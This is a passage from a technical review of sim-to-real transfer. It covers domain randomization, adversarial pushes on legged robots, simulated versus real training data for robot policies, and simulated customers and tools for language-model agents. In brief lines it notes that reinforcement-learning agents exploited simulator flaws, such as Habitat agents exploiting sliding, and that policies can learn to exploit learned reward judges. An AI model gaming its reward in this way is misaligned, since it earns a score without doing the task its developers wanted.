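Tuning the parameter ranges took several days, while tuning the forces took a few hours. Valassakis and colleagues claim only that random forces did no worse than random parameters. Random forces seem to have done better at pushing, but the policy trained on random parameters had succeeded in only 55% of simulated pushes, so it had not learned the task well even in simulation. The team also made at most two rounds of adjustment after seeing a policy run, whereas OpenAI had adjusted its ranges for months.

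Random forces may help a policy transfer to a real robot by pushing the simulated robot into many states it would not otherwise visit. If the real robot ends up in one of those states, the policy has already trained on recovering from it, whatever the cause. But the forces average to zero, so they can't closely imitate a steady effect such as a motor that is always too weak.

Policies with memory did worse in most of these tests. Trained on randomized parameters, the version with an LSTM reached its target in 3 of 21 real trials, compared with 13 for the version without one. Peng and colleagues had found the opposite in their puck experiments. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that runs of 6 to 8 seconds may be too short to infer the physics, or that their networks needed more tuning.

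### A simulator without working legs

Engineers can also leave unreliable physics out of the simulator. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, took this approach with Spot, which had to walk without a map to given coordinates in a building. Once per second, their policy received a depth image and output a walking speed and a turning rate.

In the detailed simulators, a walking controller turned these commands into joint torques, and a physics engine computed the movement of the legs 240 times per second. The crude simulator moved the body directly, without simulating the legs. It put the body wherever the commanded speed would take it, or left it in place if it would hit something.

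The real-world tests took place in an office lobby, where Boston Dynamics' own controller moved Spot's legs. Policies from the crude simulator reached the goal in all 15 runs, while those from the two detailed simulators succeeded in 40% and 67% of their runs.

One reason the crude simulator produced better policies is that it ran faster. In a comparison using a simulated Unitree A1, it generated 500 million steps of experience in three days, while a detailed simulator generated 50 million in seven. The policy with more experience did better even when the team tested both with detailed physics. The other reason is that policies trained in the detailed simulators had adapted to a simulated walking controller that, unlike the real Spot's, could become unstable at high speed. On the robot, these policies commanded low speeds and got stuck near obstacles. Those from one of the detailed simulators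 needed 108 commands per run on average, compared with 26 for those from the crude one.

Truong and colleagues then measured how much Spot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed, and added random errors of that size to the crude simulator. The success rate stayed at 100%, and the routes became more direct. This method still uses randomization, but it varies only a few numbers that the team could measure, instead of dozens that it would have had to guess.

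The real-world tests can't separate the effect of the physics from that of having ten times more experience. The method also depends on a robot that already follows speed commands well. The team acknowledges that a policy that has to learn to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, needs simulated contact.

### When randomization is guaranteed to work

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which randomization provably succeeds. They compare a policy with the best possible policy for the real system:

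$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

Here *V* is the expected total reward, and $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the real system. Unlike the performance gap, this measure is large for a robot that lies still.

Suppose the simulator has *M* possible settings, training draws each equally often, and the real system is one of them. An episode lasts *H* steps, and each step earns between 0 and 1 point. The policy with the best average return, $\pi_{\text{DR}}$, then satisfies

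$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) = O\big(D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}\big)$$

The *O* leaves out a constant factor, and *D* is an upper limit on the average number of steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other. The total loss grows roughly as the square root of the episode's length, so the loss per step is about a tenth as large in an episode 100 times as long.

This result requires a policy with memory, which can infer from the early steps which setting it is in. Without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to *H*.

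The proof also shows why the real system must be in the simulated set. If some policy loses at most *C* in every setting, then $\pi_{\text{DR}}$, which has the best average return, loses at most *C* on average, so its losses over all *M* settings add up to at most *MC*. None of these losses can be negative, because no policy beats the best one for a given setting. The loss in any single setting is therefore at most *MC*, and this bound applies to the real system because it is one of those settings.

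If the real system is not in the set, only that last step of the proof fails. The policy still has its guaranteed average over the simulators and still loses at most *MC* in each. But these guarantees imply nothing about its performance on the robot, and longer episodes no longer help. Assuming that the robot is very similar to one of the simulators may not repair the proof, because Doyle's controller failed on a plant almost identical to its model.

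Friction and mass vary continuously, so a practical simulator has infinitely many possible settings. The bound then depends on the chance of drawing settings close to those of the real system, and it weakens as that chance falls. Doubling the width of ten independent ranges, for example, cuts that chance by a factor of about 1,000.

The other assumptions are also strong. The limit *D* rules out falls from which the robot can't get up, and without it the loss can again grow in proportion to *H*. The theory assumes that training finds the best policy. The bound is also so loose that, with *M* = 100, *D* = 10 and a hidden constant of 1, it exceeds the worst possible loss until an episode lasts about 2.6 billion steps, or 20 months at 50 steps per second. The Sawyer arm's memory policies had only 60 to 80 steps per run, so their poor results don't contradict the bound.

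### Too narrow, too wide, or no parameter at all

If the randomization range is too narrow, it doesn't cover the real robot's conditions. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a 15-kilogram load on TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kilograms and stands on points instead of feet. Using a policy trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms, the physical robot sagged under the weight and failed all five trials.

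Widening the randomization range can make the policy too conservative. When the same team trained with loads of up to 20 kilograms and a much wider range of friction, the simulated robot walked on its knees, which lowered its center of mass and kept it stable. The team required upright walking, so it scored this policy at 0%.

The reward penalized kneeling only lightly. Under its published weights, a robot resting on both lower legs with its body 30 centimeters too low loses about 0.6 points per step, while following the commanded speed and turning rate earns up to 2.25. A robot that kneels under every load can therefore outscore one that stands upright and falls under the heaviest. Laikago's slower trot was a milder case of the same cautious behavior. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) adds that randomization ranges can be so wide that the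 problem becomes intractable. OpenAI's automatic method avoids this by starting with narrow ranges.

A policy that estimates its current conditions can adapt to them instead of using one compromise for all. With RMA's method and the same wide ranges, the simulated TRON 1 walked upright and completed 70% of its test segments with the heavy load and 95% on a slippery floor. Dai and colleagues did better by adapting to each new condition with real data instead of trying to cover every condition in advance. They recorded about 30 minutes of real movement in each condition, used it to adjust a neural network that predicts the robot's motion, and continued training the policy using that network as the simulator. The physical robot then succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled sheet. They did not test the wide-range policy or RMA on the physical robot, so the comparison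 with those two holds only in simulation.

No choice of randomization ranges helps when the simulator has no parameter for an effect. Cha and colleagues tested this by adding a spring to every joint of their simulated humanoid after training. A spring pulls the joint toward a fixed angle, even when the joint is still. Each spring applied 50 newton-meters of torque at 0.2 radians from that angle. Wider ranges of damping or inertia can't reproduce this effect because they produce no torque when the joint is still. Heavier limbs do produce a torque at rest, but it depends on the direction of gravity rather than the distance from a fixed angle. A weaker motor only scales down the policy's own commands.

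They commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 meters per second and trained three policies with each method:

| Training | Unaltered simulator | With joint springs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized parameters | 0.42 m/s | two fell, one stood still |
| Random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Torques from random neural networks | 0.83 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The policies trained on randomized parameters were already slow in the unaltered simulator, so better tuning might have improved their results somewhat. But the policies ranked similarly on the physical robot, which was tested on a soft gym mat 6 centimeters thick. All the policies trained with randomized parameters fell, while some of those trained with random forces and all of those trained with random networks crossed the mat.

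When a simulator leaves out an effect that matters on the real robot, engineers usually add it. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoids to copy human movement, reports that real robots often stumbled using gaits that had worked in simulation, because their stiffly held ankles did not give when a foot landed at an unusual angle. Adding random bumps to the simulated ground reduced the problem, but someone had to see the robot stumble before knowing to add them.

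Broad training sometimes covers effects nobody modeled. RMA's robot walked through mud, OpenAI's hand kept turning the cube in a rubber glove, and MonoRace finished a lap while the measured forces were outside its training ranges. The random networks in the table are another example, since nobody designed them to imitate springs. But engineers can't tell beforehand which unmodeled effects the training will cover, so they still have to test for them.

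### Small pushes at the worst moment

Testing under random conditions can miss serious weaknesses. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network, the adversary, to make a simulated ANYmal fall. They first tested a simple blind walking policy, letting the adversary push the robot's body forward, backward or sideways with up to 100 newtons. They also ran four standard tests that used random pushes within the same limit. The robot never fell in 1,000 random trials, but the adversary made it fall every time.

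One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also tried, for five minutes each, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and some of the walking commands. Three succeeded, with attacks that took 4 to 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary that could act no faster than a person.

A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but attacks within that limit still made the robot fall.

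Random pushes partly cancel out. If a robot receives 25 equal pushes, each randomly to the left or right, one direction typically outnumbers the other by about 5. An adversary can make all 25 go left. That happens by chance only once in about 34 million tries, so training will probably never include it. Even if it did, a robot that fell every time it met that sequence would lose almost nothing in average score, whereas a worst-case objective would give the sequence full weight. An adversary can also time its pushes to land just as the robot is shifting its weight.

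Shi and colleagues then attacked the controller that Miki and colleagues had used to walk a robot up the Etzel. On the physical robot, the adversary changed the walking commands by up to half a meter per second and falsified the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, but applied no force. This made ANYmal lose its balance on flat ground, and the team stopped the robot before it hit the floor. The attack failed when the orientation errors were limited to 2 degrees, and the simulator had predicted both results.

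Neither the commands nor the orientation errors could topple the simulated robot on their own. Errors of almost 3 degrees occurred during ordinary indoor walking, but they were not timed to coincide with harmful commands. The experiment therefore shows that such a failure is possible within realistic limits, but it does not measure how often it would happen in normal use.

Shi and colleagues also used the adversary to help repair the policy. They trained the policy further, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary's attacks 5% of the time. A new adversary could not topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the policy's average tracking error changed by less than 0.01 meters per second. The researchers warn that too many attacks would make the policy overly cautious. Others have applied adversarial training to humanoids, as in *Keep on Going* (2025).

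A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof, because a different adversary might succeed. Shi and colleagues had trained the simple policy to withstand an adversary that could push toward only one side. A new adversary that could push both ways then toppled it, mostly with pushes toward the other side.

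## General-purpose robots: simulated or real-world data

Most of the policies described so far do one job, such as walking, racing or turning a block. A general-purpose policy should carry out instructions given in words, with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar rooms. Developers try to build such policies by training them on very large collections of examples, but they disagree about where the examples should come from.

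The company Physical Intelligence relies mainly on teleoperation, in which people steer real robots through tasks by remote control. It trained its models π0 and π0.5 on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, or about 14 months of nonstop operation. The successor that folded laundry in an unfamiliar home, described two sections earlier, used tens of thousands of hours. At the other extreme, *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a policy, MolmoBot, that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained without any data from real robots.

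### Picking and placing without real robot data

In Ai2's simulator, a scripted program demonstrates each task. It has privileged information about every object, picks a grasp from a precomputed list, checks that the arm can reach it without colliding, and plans the motion. If it drops the object, it tries again, so the data also include recoveries from mistakes. The program randomizes the lighting, textures, friction, inertia and camera positions.

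This produced 1.7 million successful runs in more than 94,000 indoor scenes, totaling 5,704 hours of robot experience. The computing cost was $2 to $5 per hour of experience. DROID, a widely used set of real demonstrations, has 350 hours from 564 environments.

MolmoBot starts from a vision-language model trained on real images and video. The team kept the part that processes images fixed during robot training so that it would not adapt to quirks of the simulated images.

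The real-world test used a Franka arm in four rooms, with ten instructions per room, such as "put the banana in the basket." Each policy attempted each instruction three times, for 120 trials per policy. The team compared MolmoBot with versions of π0 and π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID. It also trained MolmoBot-Pi0, which has the same architecture as π0 but learned only from the simulated data.

| Room | MolmoBot | MolmoBot-Pi0 | π0.5 | π0 |
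|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 90% | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| Kitchen | 70% | 53% | 63% | 20% |
| Bedroom | 87% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Office | 70% | 50% | 57% | 13% |
| All rooms | 79% | 47% | 39% | 9% |

The most informative comparison is between MolmoBot-Pi0 and π0, because they have the same architecture but different data. MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 is harder to interpret. DROID's cameras mostly look over the robot's left or right shoulder, and Ai2's team identifies the kitchen as the room with that kind of view. π0.5 came within 7 percentage points of MolmoBot there, so its poor results elsewhere may come partly from unfamiliar camera positions. Tolerating any camera position is useful to someone setting up a robot, and a simulator can easily vary the view. But this tolerance is little evidence of whether simulated contact is accurate enough.

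The team's claim that its policies still "comfortably outperform all baselines" with the familiar camera does not hold for all of them. In the kitchen, MolmoBot-Pi0 (53%) and a small version called MolmoBot-SPOC (37%) both did worse than π0.5. The test also involved only picking and placing, which is what MolmoBot's training data for this arm cover, whereas DROID alone covers 86 tasks.

Ranjay Krishna, who directs the Ai2 group, says in The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* that the gap between simulation and reality shrinks when researchers greatly increase the variety of simulated environments, objects and cameras. His team's experiments support this only in part. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved real-world grasping. With the number held at 50,000, adding more kinds of object helped in simulation but soon stopped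 helping on the robot, and adding more environments made little difference in either setting. The team suggests that a few kinds of object already include enough different shapes, and that pretraining on real images may make extra environments unnecessary.

Doors were much harder. A version of MolmoBot trained only on doors and run on a wheeled two-armed robot grasped the handle in four of nine real trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults affected five of the nine trials, so the result is a poor measure of the policy.

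### When copying stops helping

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that uses two color cameras and the robot's body sensors to make a Unitree G1 humanoid walk up to a bowl and pick it up. Ten times per second, the policy outputs 15 numbers that set the walking speed, body height, waist and arm positions, and gripper opening. A separate, already trained controller moves the legs and keeps the robot balanced.

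The team again used a scripted demonstrator, which produced 150,000 runs in about as many scenes. A policy that copied 5,000 of these runs succeeded in 40% of simulated tests. The success rate rose to 67% with 50,000 runs and stayed there with all 150,000.

Rayyan and colleagues attribute the copying policy's failures to its lack of information that the script has. The script works through fixed stages (walk, reach, descend, close, lift) and keeps track of the current one. The camera images just before and just after it switches from walking to reaching are nearly identical, but the correct actions are completely different. More examples of the same behavior don't resolve this ambiguity. The policy tended to reach too early, when the bowl was near but still too far away to grasp, and miss. A policy given the last few images might partly infer the stage, but the team lacked the computing power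 to test that.

It used reinforcement learning instead. The simulator puts eight copies of the robot in exactly the same starting situation, and each acts slightly differently because of random noise in the policy. A run that lifts the bowl scores 1 and any other run scores 0. The program then compares each run with its own group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of run *i*, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If six of the eight runs succeed, each success gets about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73, so training moves the policy away from whatever the two failures did. If all eight runs have the same result, the program discards them because there is nothing to compare. A person could hardly return a physical robot and its surroundings to exactly the same position eight times.

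This raised the simulated success rate from 67% to 83%. The same procedure reached at most 42% when it started from the policy that had copied only 5,000 runs, probably because too many groups failed completely. On the real robot, in rooms it had not seen, the final policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials (73.3%), compared with 17 of 30 for the policy trained only by copying. Those trials involved only bowls. A version trained on many kinds of object reached 62% in simulation, and the team tested it only informally on the robot.

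FetchMan and MolmoBot also report conflicting results on which design choices help transfer. FetchMan failed all ten real walk-and-grasp trials when the team replaced its image encoder with SigLIP, and failed all ten again when the policy output absolute joint positions instead of changes in position. MolmoBot uses both a SigLIP encoder and absolute positions. Ai2's team found that absolute positions worked much better than changes in position on the real arm, although the two had performed about equally well in simulation.

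### Vedder's prediction

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder, who has worked on Physical Intelligence's models, expects a program resembling FetchMan's two stages to win. Language models first imitated text from the internet, then better-chosen text, and then improved through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Vedder places robotics somewhere between the first two steps. Because robots that only imitate are unreliable, and having people correct them on every new task would take too much labor, he wants to build simulated copies of real situations, run reinforcement learning there, and return the policy to the robot. He specifies a "traditional" simulator, meaning a physics engine rather than a learned simulator.

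FetchMan supports the order of the steps, since imitation stopped improving, reinforcement learning kept improving, and reinforcement learning needed a competent policy to start from. The comparison with language is the weak point, because a correct arithmetic answer stays correct after training, while a grasp that succeeds in a simulator may depend on the simulator's friction. Reinforcement learning tends to find such grasps, as Habitat's agents learned to exploit sliding. Training on physical robots avoids that problem, although it needs robot time and usually a person. Vedder's proposal therefore depends on how faithfully engineers can simulate real contact, and they still have to guess some contact properties when they build scenes from scans.

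### Levine's case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in the essay *Sporks of AGI* that simulations, videos of people, and recordings made with hand-held grippers are useful additions to real robot data but poor replacements for it.

A robot can learn a behavior from a substitute for real-world data, such as simulation, only if the behavior works on the robot, the substitute can show it, and the model treats the two situations as the same. Levine's main point concerns the third condition. A more capable model is better at distinguishing simulated images from real ones, so it can learn to act differently in each, and less of what it learns in simulation then carries over. Designers can hide the differences, but this removes information the model could have used. They also have to choose by hand which differences to hide, and such choices tend to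 become bottlenecks as models grow.

Bousmalis and colleagues used a domain classifier to hide such differences from their grasping model, and Ai2's frozen image encoder is a milder restriction of the same kind. Both helped or at least did no obvious harm, but neither experiment tested the prediction that these restrictions harm larger models more.

One reader of the essay replied, using Levine's own comparison to tennis, that players build most of their skill in drills and only then need strong opponents. Another suggested that generated images may improve faster than models learn to detect them, which would leave little difference to hide from the models. That is plausible for appearance but doesn't cover contact, since a simulated cup can look perfect and still slip differently from a real one. MolmoBot is stronger evidence against a strict reading of Levine, because it shows that simulated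 data can replace real robot data for at least one family of tasks. Its team doesn't claim more than that. They write that reliable use may still require data from the robot's actual surroundings, and they hope simulation will free people to record what is hard to simulate. Levine accepts simulated data as a supplement, so the two positions are closer than they may appear.

### The 100,000-year shortage

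Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates how much real data robots might need by comparison with the text and images used to train large vision-language models, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of data and had taken about a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset of comparable size would take about 100,000 years.

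Ken Goldberg doubts that simulation can fill the gap. He says it works for flying and walking but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimeter can make a gripper drop a glass of water. He recommends combining learning with conventional engineering to get robots working now, and letting them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. The Robot Report contrasts his view with that of Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids to do factory work or even surgery within a few years.

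The estimate is best read as an illustration, because reading time doesn't measure how much a robot needs to learn, and nobody has shown that robots need as much data as language models. Current robot policies such as MolmoBot and π0 also start from models already trained on text and images, so they already have part of the 100,000 years of data. Ambi's figures show that the collection rate isn't fixed, although 22 years of sorting packages provides much less variety than 22 years of housework would.

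Simulation could close the gap in the quantity of data. At Ai2's cost of $2 to $5 per hour, 100,000 years of simulated experience would cost between $1.8 billion and $4.4 billion. Goldberg objects to the quality of simulated data, and MolmoBot addresses that objection only for tasks that tolerate some imprecision. A gripper can be several millimeters off and still pick up a banana, for example. Ai2's simulator handles rigid and hinged objects, but the team lists soft objects and tasks with demanding contact as open problems.

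### Training on both

Co-training avoids the choice by training one policy on simulated and real data together. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

Each term measures the policy's error in predicting the demonstrated actions in one dataset. The ratio α is the probability that a training example comes from simulation. The policy learns only from real data when α = 0 and only from simulated data when α = 1, which is zero-shot transfer.

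The ratio matters because the datasets differ greatly in size. Suppose an engineer has 50 real demonstrations and 3,000 simulated ones of equal length. Drawing at random from the combined pile gives α = 0.984, so less than 2% of the examples used in training are real. At α = 0.9, each real demonstration is drawn nearly 7 times as often as each simulated one, and at α = 0.5, 60 times as often. The real data hardly influence the policy if α is too high, but if it is too low, the policy may overfit to the 50 real demonstrations and gain little from the simulated ones. The best value has to be found by experiment, and Maddukuri and colleagues call the choice crucial. *HyperSim* (2026), another framework for training robot arms, sets α only slightly below 1.

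Maddukuri and colleagues used a Franka arm in a kitchen and a Fourier GR-1 humanoid at a table. Each robot had three different tasks, with 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. The tasks included moving objects from a counter to a sink, closing a cabinet door and pouring a ball out of a cup. To make the simulated data, a program cut a few dozen human demonstrations into segments, moved each segment to fit new object positions, and joined the segments into thousands of new runs.

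Some of the simulated data came from loose copies of the real tasks. The rest, including a set of 72,000 kitchen demonstrations, already existed and was not made for those tasks. Adding simulated data improved real performance by an average of 38% over training on the real data alone, even though the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones. But the real datasets were tiny, and Bousmalis and colleagues found that simulated images helped most when real ones were scarce, so a company with 10,000 hours of real demonstrations should not expect the same gain.

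Training large models on a mix of simulated and real-world data is already common. NVIDIA trained the humanoid model presented in *GR00T N1* (2025) on real robot runs, videos of people and synthetic data.

### Video models as simulators

A simulator can itself be a trained network. A physics engine computes each new state *s* from equations with parameters ξ. A learned world model of the video kind keeps no list of positions and speeds. It predicts the next image from recent images and the robot's action:

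$$\text{physics engine: } s_{t+1}=f_\xi(s_t,a_t)\qquad\quad \text{video model: } \hat o_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid o_{t-h},\dots,o_t,a_t)$$

The engineer feeds each predicted image *ô* back in as input, gets the policy's next action, and repeats this until the run ends. In the use of Cosmos-Transfer described earlier, by contrast, a physics engine computes the motion and the video model only redraws it.

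Learning from video is attractive because nobody has to write down how cloth folds or a sponge deforms. If the training videos contain enough folding, the model can learn to predict it. The model may therefore capture effects for which a physics engine has no parameter.

A video model makes different kinds of errors from a physics engine. A physics engine with the wrong friction coefficient is consistently wrong, and an engineer can measure the coefficient and correct it. A video model can show a cup changing shape, an object disappearing after it passes behind the gripper, or a grasp succeeding when the fingers never touched anything. The last error is especially likely if most of the training videos show successful grasps. Mistakes also accumulate, because each image depends on the ones before it. If every predicted image had a 1% chance of an error that changes the outcome, only about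 37% of 100-image runs would stay correct.

A physics engine can report whether the bowl has left the table, but a video model needs a second network to judge this from the images. A policy trained this way can learn to exploit both networks. A closed carton may also be full in one run of the video model and empty in the next, so FetchMan's comparison of eight runs from an identical start would partly reflect luck.

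### Testing in simulation

Even a team that trains only on real data may want to test in simulation, because real trials are slow and hard to repeat. NVIDIA built a test platform called RoboLab for this purpose. Its first benchmark has 120 tabletop tasks, which test whether a policy can recognize colors and sizes, stack and reorient objects, and follow instructions such as "pick the orange or the lime." The software gives partial credit, measures how smoothly the robot moves, and logs events such as dropped objects. In one test, a robot told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin did so and then added an orange, an error that a success rate alone would have missed.

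NVIDIA also criticizes benchmarks that test a policy in the same simulated environment that generated its training data, because a high score may show only that the policy has memorized the setup. Ai2's simulated tests have a milder form of this problem. They use new houses and objects, and sometimes a different renderer, but they belong to the same family of simulations as MolmoBot's training data. MolmoBot succeeded 64% of the time on average over seven tests, compared with 10% for π0.5.

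The same team's real-world trials reversed the simulated ranking of two policies. On a simulated picking test with a DROID-style camera, π0.5 scored 18% and MolmoBot-SPOC 70%. In the real kitchen, where the task was the harder one of picking and placing, π0.5 succeeded in 63% of trials and MolmoBot-SPOC in 37%. Across the seven policies with both scores, the correlation between simulated and real results is about 0.66, compared with 0.9 or more in the studies that scanned the actual workspace. Running more trials can't make a simulator's ranking fair if its images resemble one policy's training data but not another's.

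### Which comparisons hold up

NVIDIA's strongest point is that estimating a policy's success rate precisely takes many trials. If a policy succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, the interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. Few teams can run a thousand trials on a physical robot. The table applies similar arithmetic to the main comparisons in this dispute, using the published counts and a simple approximation for the difference between two rates.

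| Comparison | Trials each | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot over π0.5, all rooms | 120 | 40 | 29 to 51 |
| MolmoBot over π0.5, kitchen only | 30 | 7 | −17 to 30 |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 over π0, all rooms | 120 | 38 | 27 to 48 |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 over π0.5, all rooms | 120 | 8 | −5 to 20 |
| FetchMan after reinforcement learning, simulated | 100 | 16 | 4 to 28 |
| FetchMan after reinforcement learning, real | 30 | 17 | −7 to 40 |

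An interval that includes zero means the trials can't show which policy is better. FetchMan's improvement from reinforcement learning is therefore fairly well established in simulation but not on the robot. The simulated figure is probably a little high, because the team chose the best version of each policy using the same 100 test situations.

MolmoBot's overall lead over π0.5 easily passes this test, but the test treats all 120 trials as independent, and they took place in only four rooms. The lead was 63 points in the workroom and 77 in the bedroom, but 7 in the kitchen and 13 in the office. If each room counts as one observation, the interval for the average lead in new rooms runs from −16 to 96 points. MolmoBot was clearly better on these 40 instructions in these four rooms with the team's camera placement, but how far that result extends to other rooms is unknown.

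MolmoBot-Pi0's advantage over π0 is the most solid result. It appeared in every room, including the kitchen, where it was 33 points. It shows that training on a large simulated dataset can produce a better pick-and-place policy than training on a particular collection of real data. It does not show that an hour of simulation is as useful as an hour of teleoperation, because the two collections differed in size, tasks and camera positions. A direct test would train the same architecture separately on equal amounts of simulated and real data for the same tasks. It would need about 290 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%.

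## AI agents between training environments and deployment

Software agents also practice in simulated environments, but these simulate customers, websites and other programs instead of a robot's physical surroundings, such as a floor, a table or a racetrack. Such an agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. The developer gives it a written task and a list of tools with descriptions. The model writes a request to one of the tools, a program carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. At the end, another program scores the run, and in reinforcement learning that score is the reward.

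Having AI agents practice on real customers would be slow and sometimes harmful, so developers build simulated environments. τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, has an invented airline and shop, each with its own database and rules. A second language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the expected state.

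### A robotics problem under another name

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the difference between training environments and real use is the sim-to-real gap, and that AI researchers are reinventing methods roboticists already have. They divide the gap into four parts, using a scheme from work on robots and reinforcement learning such as *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025).

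| Part | For a robot | For a software agent | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | camera images, joint readings | requests, tool descriptions, tool output | typing errors, another language |
| Action | motor commands | calls to the available tools | two tools with the same name |
| Transition | how bodies move and collide | what a tool does when called | a timeout, an incomplete reply |
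| Reward | the task's score | success, but also cost and delay | a hidden fee |

Observation corresponds to perception, and transition corresponds to dynamics. Liu and colleagues count everything a user writes as observation, which fits a single request. But in a conversation, the user's next message depends on what the agent just said, so the user is also part of the dynamics, like a puck that the robot pushes.

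The paper is a proposal, and its one worked example comes from a separate study of requests in different languages. The software behind a tool often accepts only English values, so an agent can understand a Chinese request and pick the right tool but still fail because it fills in a Chinese word. Switching from English to Chinese raised the error rate from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although their training data probably contained far less Igbo. This suggests that poor comprehension was not the main problem with Chinese.

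### Customers who are too easy

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 participants online to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. Every participant talked to the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. They also ran that agent with 31 language models in the customer's role.

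The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, with a highest success rate of 77.8%. Robotics researchers would call this difference of up to 14 percentage points for one policy a performance gap.

The simulated customers were wordier and more cooperative than real people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15% of theirs. Simulators tended to supply every detail at once, whereas a person might open with a first name and a vague request. People used more accusatory language, while some simulators were quicker to suggest another approach. An agent can do well with such simulated customers even if it is bad at asking for missing information or calming someone down.

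More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The agent appeared to perform worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than with real participants, which the team attributes to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions. To make GPT-5-mini more humanlike, the team also wrote instructions based on the differences it had found. Some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates with the model moved further from its rates with people.

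Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and then checking it with other users and tasks. This is the closest equivalent to system identification, though they don't use the term, because it fits the simulator to measurements of what it simulates. The Habitat study had no such separate check.

The study's human baseline is itself partly simulated, since the participants were paid to play a role and had no bookings to lose. This makes it hard to interpret the participants' disagreement with τ-bench's automatic score. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Role-players may be too easily satisfied, but the check may also reject valid solutions that its designers did not expect.

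### Randomizing the tools

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) applies domain randomization to the tools. It alters 199 single-request tasks in 22 ways, each imitating a fault from a published study or a bug report about real agent software. In one bug report, a user's typing error led an agent to call a tool that did not exist.

Across 21 models, typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Duplicate or similar tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, a tool that failed on its first call by about 30, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40. The team classes the misleading descriptions as a reward gap because they concern each tool's cost and speed. But they change only the text the agent reads, so a roboticist would probably call this a perception gap.

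Larger models did better on the clean tasks but not reliably on the altered ones. In the LoopTool family, accuracy on clean tasks rose from 71% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 32 billion, but accuracy after a tool failure fell from 42% to 38%. The test included no open model above 32 billion parameters and only one closed model, OpenAI's o4-mini, so these results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

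The team then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 altered examples. It deliberately left out failing tools, to see whether practice with other faults would help with those too. The accuracies below follow from the published scores and drops:

| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | Clean tasks | Misleading descriptions | Tool fails on first call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 61% | 16% | 37% |
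| Imitation of clean examples | 60% | 16% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 64% | 19% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning, altered examples | 64% | 31% | 41% |

Training on altered examples closed about 27% of the gap for failing tools, compared with training on clean ones. The team attributes this improvement to persistence. After an error message, the model gave up in about 240 runs, down from 380, although runs that ended in a wrong call rose from 428 to about 460. About half of the improvement only offset an earlier loss, because reinforcement learning on clean examples had apparently made the model worse at recovering from errors. Imitation weakened recovery far more, probably because the clean examples never showed a tool failing.

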